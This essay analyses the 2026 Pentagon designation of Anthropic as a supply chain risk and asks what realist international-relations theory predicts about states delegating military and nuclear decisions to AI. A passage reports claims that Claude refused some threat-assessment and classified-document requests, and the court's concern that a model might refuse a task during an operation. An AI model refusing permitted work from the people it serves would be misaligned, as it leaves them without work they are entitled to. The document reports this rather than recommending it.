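In 2026 the American government penalised a company for keeping limits on what its AI could do. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports, citing the company's court filing, that the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on being able to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

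The talks failed, and in February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 4 March Hegseth notified the company that it was a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Thubron reports in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that military contractors now had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work. The label usually applies to firms connected with foreign adversaries, and Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive it.

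Because there were two laws, there were two lawsuits, and they have come out differently.

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Meaning of "risk" in the law | An adversary who may sabotage a system | Any person who could disrupt or manipulate it |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
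| Was it retaliation? | Yes | No |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no evidence that the company would sabotage its own model. She called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

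The majority in Washington held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

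The second ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government urged the full court to refuse on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed three rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

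The case is an imperfect example of a state punishing restraint. Any customer may refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and an army has good reason to want equipment that works when needed. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the Pentagon, adds that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. The dispute also concerned surveillance, so nobody can tell how much of the penalty was for the limit on weapons. Anthropic justified that limit by claiming that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets, which leaves open whether it would object to a more reliable model doing so.

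Still, a customer who merely disliked the terms could have ended the contract. The designation also stopped other companies from using Claude in their military work, so refusing cost Anthropic more than the one contract. If a government imposes a loss *S* on firms that refuse, the expected penalty *pF* has to outweigh that loss as well as the gain *g* from delegating:

*pF* > *g* + *S*.

Suppose a supplier would gain 5 by letting an army use its AI to select and attack targets without human approval, but expects to lose 8 in lawsuits and reputation if it does, so it refuses. If it would now lose 4 by refusing, it does better to agree and lose a net 3. No penalty for autonomous weapons exists to offset the loss from refusing, so at present *pF* comes mostly from what customers, employees and courts might do. Anthropic kept its two limits anyway, which suggests that it expected to lose more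 by dropping them, or that its managers cared about something other than profit.

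## Does realism predict that the norm will fail?

The Pentagon wanted a capability and punished the company that withheld it. A realist could infer from this that states will hand decisions to AI wherever that makes them stronger, and will put pressure on anyone who gets in the way. But other realists have tried to explain why states forgo weapons that would have been useful, and their explanations are more compatible with a norm against delegating authority to AI.

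### What realists have in common

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) lists five assumptions that realists start from. No authority stands above states, each state has some capacity to attack the others, and none can be certain what the others intend. Each wants above all to survive and thinks strategically about how to do so, although it may miscalculate. He concludes that states always compete for power and cooperate only as far as that competition allows.

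These assumptions do not imply that states will delegate decisions to AI. An AI system that fires on the wrong targets weakens the army using it, and a ruler who loses control of the army may not survive. To predict delegation, a realist also needs a view of what makes a state safer, and realists disagree about that.

### Four realist predictions

As an offensive realist, Mearsheimer thinks states seek more power than their rivals because they can never be sure they are safe. He argues that international institutions, meaning the rules on how states should cooperate and compete, reflect the distribution of power and have no independent effect on what states do. If he is right, great powers will refuse limits on any delegation their armed forces find useful, though they may sign rules that require them to give up little. The United States and Russia have opposed binding rules on autonomous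 weapons, which fits this prediction.

The history of the nuclear taboo fits realism less well. Tannenwald argues that the taboo arose partly against the wishes of the United States, which wanted to rely on nuclear weapons for its security. Protest movements, the United Nations and states without nuclear weapons pushed for it. The stalemate between the superpowers contributed only in the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had formed. If she is right, weaker states and private citizens can create a norm that a great power doesn't want.

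Stephen Krasner, another realist, expects norms to survive without being obeyed. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) calls this organized hypocrisy. Leaders have to appeal to several audiences, so they endorse a principle in public and violate it when power or interest requires. His main example is the principle that states should not interfere in one another's government, which states have professed and violated for more than two centuries. The book version, *Sovereignty*, adds that rulers care mostly about staying in power. Applied to AI, his theory suggests that governments will keep proclaiming human control while real authority moves to machines.

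Defensive realists are more hopeful because they think a state is often safest when it avoids alarming its rivals. Charles Glaser, a leading defensive realist, argues that power alone doesn't determine how safe a state is. In his view, as the George Washington University magazine GW Research (2012) explains it, a state is also safer if it is easy to defend, for example because an ocean separates it from its rivals or because it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). A country that secure can safely keep people in charge of some decisions even if its rival decides faster. Two such rivals should be able to refrain from delegating if restraint makes both safer and each can see a breach in time to respond, much like the two banks that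 could deter each other by matching.

In *Realists as Idealists*, Mearsheimer (2011) objects that Glaser describes what rational states should do, and that many states have done otherwise. He argues that the first state to follow Glaser's advice would live among reckless neighbours, and might have to seek more power, or even start a preventive war, to protect itself. Similarly, if one country requires a person to approve every attack while an aggressive neighbour automates its army, the first country may have good reason to automate too. If a treaty took effect only once all the great powers had joined, none of them would have to go first, but somebody would still have to persuade them to join.

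Jack Snyder, also a defensive realist, attributes reckless behaviour to domestic politics. In Mearsheimer's summary, Snyder thinks governments are especially prone to it when powerful interest groups trade favours. On that account, a government that depends on companies selling military AI might delegate more to AI than its security justifies.

Scott Sagan, in a 2004 essay on realism and ethical norms, and T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), explain nuclear restraint by prudence and precedent. On their account, a leader who used a nuclear weapon would damage the country's reputation and teach others that the weapon is usable. The United States has particular reason to avoid setting that example, because it can win most wars without nuclear weapons and would lose this advantage if others began to use them. Leaders keep this tradition of restraint because it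 serves them, and they can do so without finding the weapon unthinkable.

Some evidence from public opinion supports the distinction. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino 2013) reports a survey experiment on how Americans felt about using nuclear weapons. Their aversion was weak, and their answers depended mostly on how useful the weapon would be militarily. This weakens the case for relying on a taboo, but a prudent leader might still hold back for fear of setting a precedent.

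| Theory | Prediction about delegation to AI | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mearsheimer's offensive realism | Great powers refuse limits on useful delegation | A great power accepts and keeps a binding limit that its own armed forces opposed |
| Krasner's organized hypocrisy | Governments proclaim human control while AI systems gain real authority | Officials use AI more and more, yet still catch its errors and overrule it |
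| Glaser's defensive realism | Rivals hold back if restraint makes both safer and each can detect a breach | Both conditions hold and the rivals delegate anyway |
| Sagan's and Paul's prudence | Restraint lasts where a breach would set an example dangerous to the violator | A government openly delegates although its advisers expect imitation to harm it |

A determined realist could explain away almost any of these observations. In *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, published by the University of California's IGCC, a researcher points out that even the most calculating leader suffers consequences for acts that others see as illegitimate. If a realist counts disapproval among those consequences, then restraint and delegation are both consistent with self-interest. The predictions test realism only if the realist says beforehand how much disapproval would hurt a leader.

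### What nuclear powers have promised

A government has most to fear from its own AI system when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, since a mistake could destroy the country. A norm against delegating this decision should therefore be easy to establish. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) gives the wording of the main pledges.

| Pledge | What people are to control | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
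|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| Britain, 2022 | Its nuclear weapons, through "human political control" | It doesn't say |
| France, with Britain and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| Presidents Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

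Russia joined none of these pledges, and they are not legally binding. Shanahan (2025) shows in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* how easily a government can drop such language. The US State Department drafted a political declaration on military AI that asked governments to keep human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

Krasner distinguishes conventions, in which rulers promise to follow some practice at home whatever others do, from contracts, in which each ruler keeps a promise only as long as the others keep theirs. The Geneva Protocol was a contract, while the nuclear pledges are closer to conventions. If China let an AI system decide on a launch, the American pledge would still apply until a president changed it, and China would lose none of the benefits the pledge had given it.

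Governments have been less willing to accept similar language at the United Nations. In late 2025 more than a hundred states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee for a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which called for human control over these weapons. The United States and Russia voted against it. This doesn't mean that either plans to delegate launch decisions to AI, since a great power may be content to follow a practice while refusing to let other states turn it into a rule. Tannenwald notes that the United States and other nuclear powers have consistently voted against resolutions that declare nuclear use illegal, yet none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

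The pledges hardly help to decide between the four theories. AI Frontiers suggests that Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered letting AI decide on a launch. If so, they gave up nothing by agreeing, and even Mearsheimer would expect great powers to sign such an agreement.

AI that could find an enemy's submarines is a harder test of the norm, because using it would give a government an advantage. Submarines are the part of a nuclear force most likely to survive a surprise attack, so a country that could track them might be tempted to strike first. None of the four pledges restricts this use of AI. Lin thinks states are very unlikely to agree on limits, because nobody could verify them. Satellites can photograph a missile silo or a shipyard, but not software. Inspectors would need to read the code that was running, and a government could easily disguise what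 that code was for.

Mearsheimer would attribute the lack of limits on tracking submarines to the advantage that tracking gives, and Glaser would attribute it to the difficulty of verifying such limits. Tracking them is not itself delegation, since a person can still decide what to do with the information. But a rule that a person must approve each launch would be just as hard to verify.

### Would any government let AI launch nuclear weapons?

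AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Opponents could feed an AI system false data, and developers have no data from nuclear wars to train it on. American law calls for a human in the loop. Elected leaders who proposed to hand over the decision would face a public outcry, and few politicians doubt their own judgement enough to want to. Authoritarian leaders like to keep decisions for themselves. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch.

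Armed forces also have little need for AI in nuclear decisions. They want AI to find moving targets and strike them quickly, thousands of times over, but they choose most nuclear targets in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was about nuclear decisions.

The opposing argument begins with a weakness in nuclear deterrence. A government gains little by retaliating once the missiles have landed, and its leader may be dead by then or may refuse to kill millions of people for no benefit. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would retaliate automatically. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, considers whether such a device would strengthen deterrence.

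The case for it is that an enemy who knows the reply is certain has less reason to test the other side's nerve.

Johnson also gives the case against the device, which is that nobody can stop it once it is switched on, so a false signal, a hacker or a third country faking an attack could start a nuclear war. He reports a consensus among nuclear-armed states that this danger outweighs any benefit. He also acknowledges that his own arguments are mostly deductive, because there is so little evidence on nuclear escalation.

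The balance depends on two probabilities. Let *a* be the amount by which automation reduces the chance of an enemy attack, and *f* the chance that it launches by mistake. If a mistaken launch is as bad as an enemy attack, automation makes the country safer only if

*a* > *f*.

Suppose the chance of an attack is 0.2 per cent a year and automation halves it, so that *a* is 0.1 per cent. If the system makes one mistake in 50 years on average, *f* is 2 per cent a year, or 20 times as large. But if leaders think an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of attacking during a month-long crisis, halving that risk cuts it by 2.5 percentage points, while the chance of a mistake in that month is about 0.17 per cent. They would then have a reason to switch the system on until the crisis ended, unless the crisis made false signals much more common.

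### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built something like this in the 1980s. Johnson describes Perimeter, known in the West as the Dead Hand, as an automated system for nuclear retaliation, and mentions media reports that it now uses AI. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a system that was only partly automated. Soviet leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that would transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. The Soviet Union also considered a version without the officers but did not build it.

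Perimeter is a partial counterexample to the claim that no government would delegate launch. The officers had formal authority, but they would have known little beyond what the system showed them, so much of the real authority lay with the machine. But Soviet leaders gave up the decision only for a situation in which they expected to be dead. President Eisenhower made a similar arrangement with people rather than a machine in the late 1950s, when he authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack kept them from reaching him. A country in which one person controls every launch may have a particularly strong reason to make such arrangements, because an enemy could disable its command by killing that person.

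The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years, so it could hardly have deterred an enemy in the way Schelling imagined. But a leader who trusted Perimeter to retaliate could wait for proof of an attack instead of launching on a warning that might be false. If Perimeter worked that way, this delegation may have made both superpowers safer, and a defensive realist could have recommended it. Defensive realism therefore supports a norm against delegation only where human control is safer.

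Secrecy also weakens the argument from precedent. A government that secretly delegates authority to AI sets no example until somebody finds out. Fear of being imitated could stop a government from announcing that AI will decide on a launch, but it is a much weaker reason not to build such a system in secret.

### Human control on paper

Krasner's prediction could hold even if no government gives AI the launch codes. Lin imagines a chain of command in which AI processes all the satellite and radar data and sends the president a high-confidence recommendation to launch. The president still decides, but has no other information with which to judge the recommendation.

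In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer that was in operational use, and the computer signalled a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic training tape contains exactly the data that a real attack would produce. People could look for evidence outside the system and conclude that the alarm was false.

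Leaders may not know how much they depend on AI. Shanahan, a retired American general, points out that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and that many ordinary intelligence systems also influence what a president hears. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports on enemy troop movements, and the summary could shape a recommendation about nuclear weapons without anyone mentioning the model. Shanahan recommends that analysts disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

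Time pressure makes careful review harder. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and decide how to respond, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could cut this to under ten. A president with six minutes may have little choice but to accept the system's assessment.

So far this is mostly a warning about the future. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The American pledge also covers the actions that inform a president's decision, so a warning system run entirely by AI would seem to violate it. It would not violate the Biden-Xi statement, which covers only the decision. Krasner's prediction would look weaker if governments gave leaders a source of warning that didn't depend on AI, and if leaders in exercises regularly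 rejected false alarms that the AI system had marked as real.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Firms face some of the same pressure from rivals as states do. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in its models. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

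Offensive realism would predict this change if it applied to firms, because a company that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up or pull ahead. The condition also makes the pledge a much weaker model for the industry. If three companies that were about equally advanced adopted it, none would have to pause, even if all three lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge would bind only a company with a clear lead, which would lose the least by pausing.

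Krasner's theory fits less well, because a hypocritical company would have left the old pledge in place and ignored it, whereas Anthropic changed the pledge in public. But the new policy may leave room for hypocrisy if Anthropic can decide for itself whether its lead is significant. A defensive realist would expect Anthropic to restore the stronger pledge if its competitors made the same one and outsiders could check that they were keeping it. If Anthropic refused even then, its concern about competitors would look like an excuse.

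The revision is only indirect evidence about a norm against delegation, because it concerns which models a company develops, not who makes decisions. A company could develop more capable models as fast as possible and still require a person to approve every decision to dismiss an employee. Competition also explains the revision better than it explains Anthropic's decision, around the same time, to keep its ban on lethal autonomous warfare even though this lost it business.

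### Where realism is silent

Realism is a theory of states, and a company such as Anthropic has a government above it. Congress could require every American AI company to pause under the same conditions, which would remove much of the disadvantage of pausing alone. No authority can require the same of the United States and China. A government can also pressure a firm against restraint, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The behavior of firms is therefore weak evidence about whether realism is right about states.

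Even when the actors are states, some realists don't try to predict what a particular government will do. Mearsheimer notes that Kenneth Waltz, the most influential defensive realist, claimed to explain international outcomes and thought that the behaviour of individual states needed a separate theory. A follower of Waltz might predict that states that delegate badly will lose power to states that delegate well, but not which states will delegate.

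Many decisions that governments could hand to AI also have little to do with power between states. If a ministry lets an AI system decide who gets a disability pension, neighbouring states are no more or less secure. Realism gives no particular reason to expect the ministry to do this or not, and voters, courts and budgets probably matter more.

Krasner also notes that realists of Waltz's kind assume states make their own decisions, so their theory doesn't cover a state whose institutions and leaders someone else has chosen. His example is Czechoslovakia after the Soviet invasion of 1968, whose policies reflected what Moscow had imposed. Realism might similarly fail to fully explain the actions of a small country that ran its ministries on a foreign company's AI, because the company's training choices could influence thousands of decisions while officials kept their formal authority.
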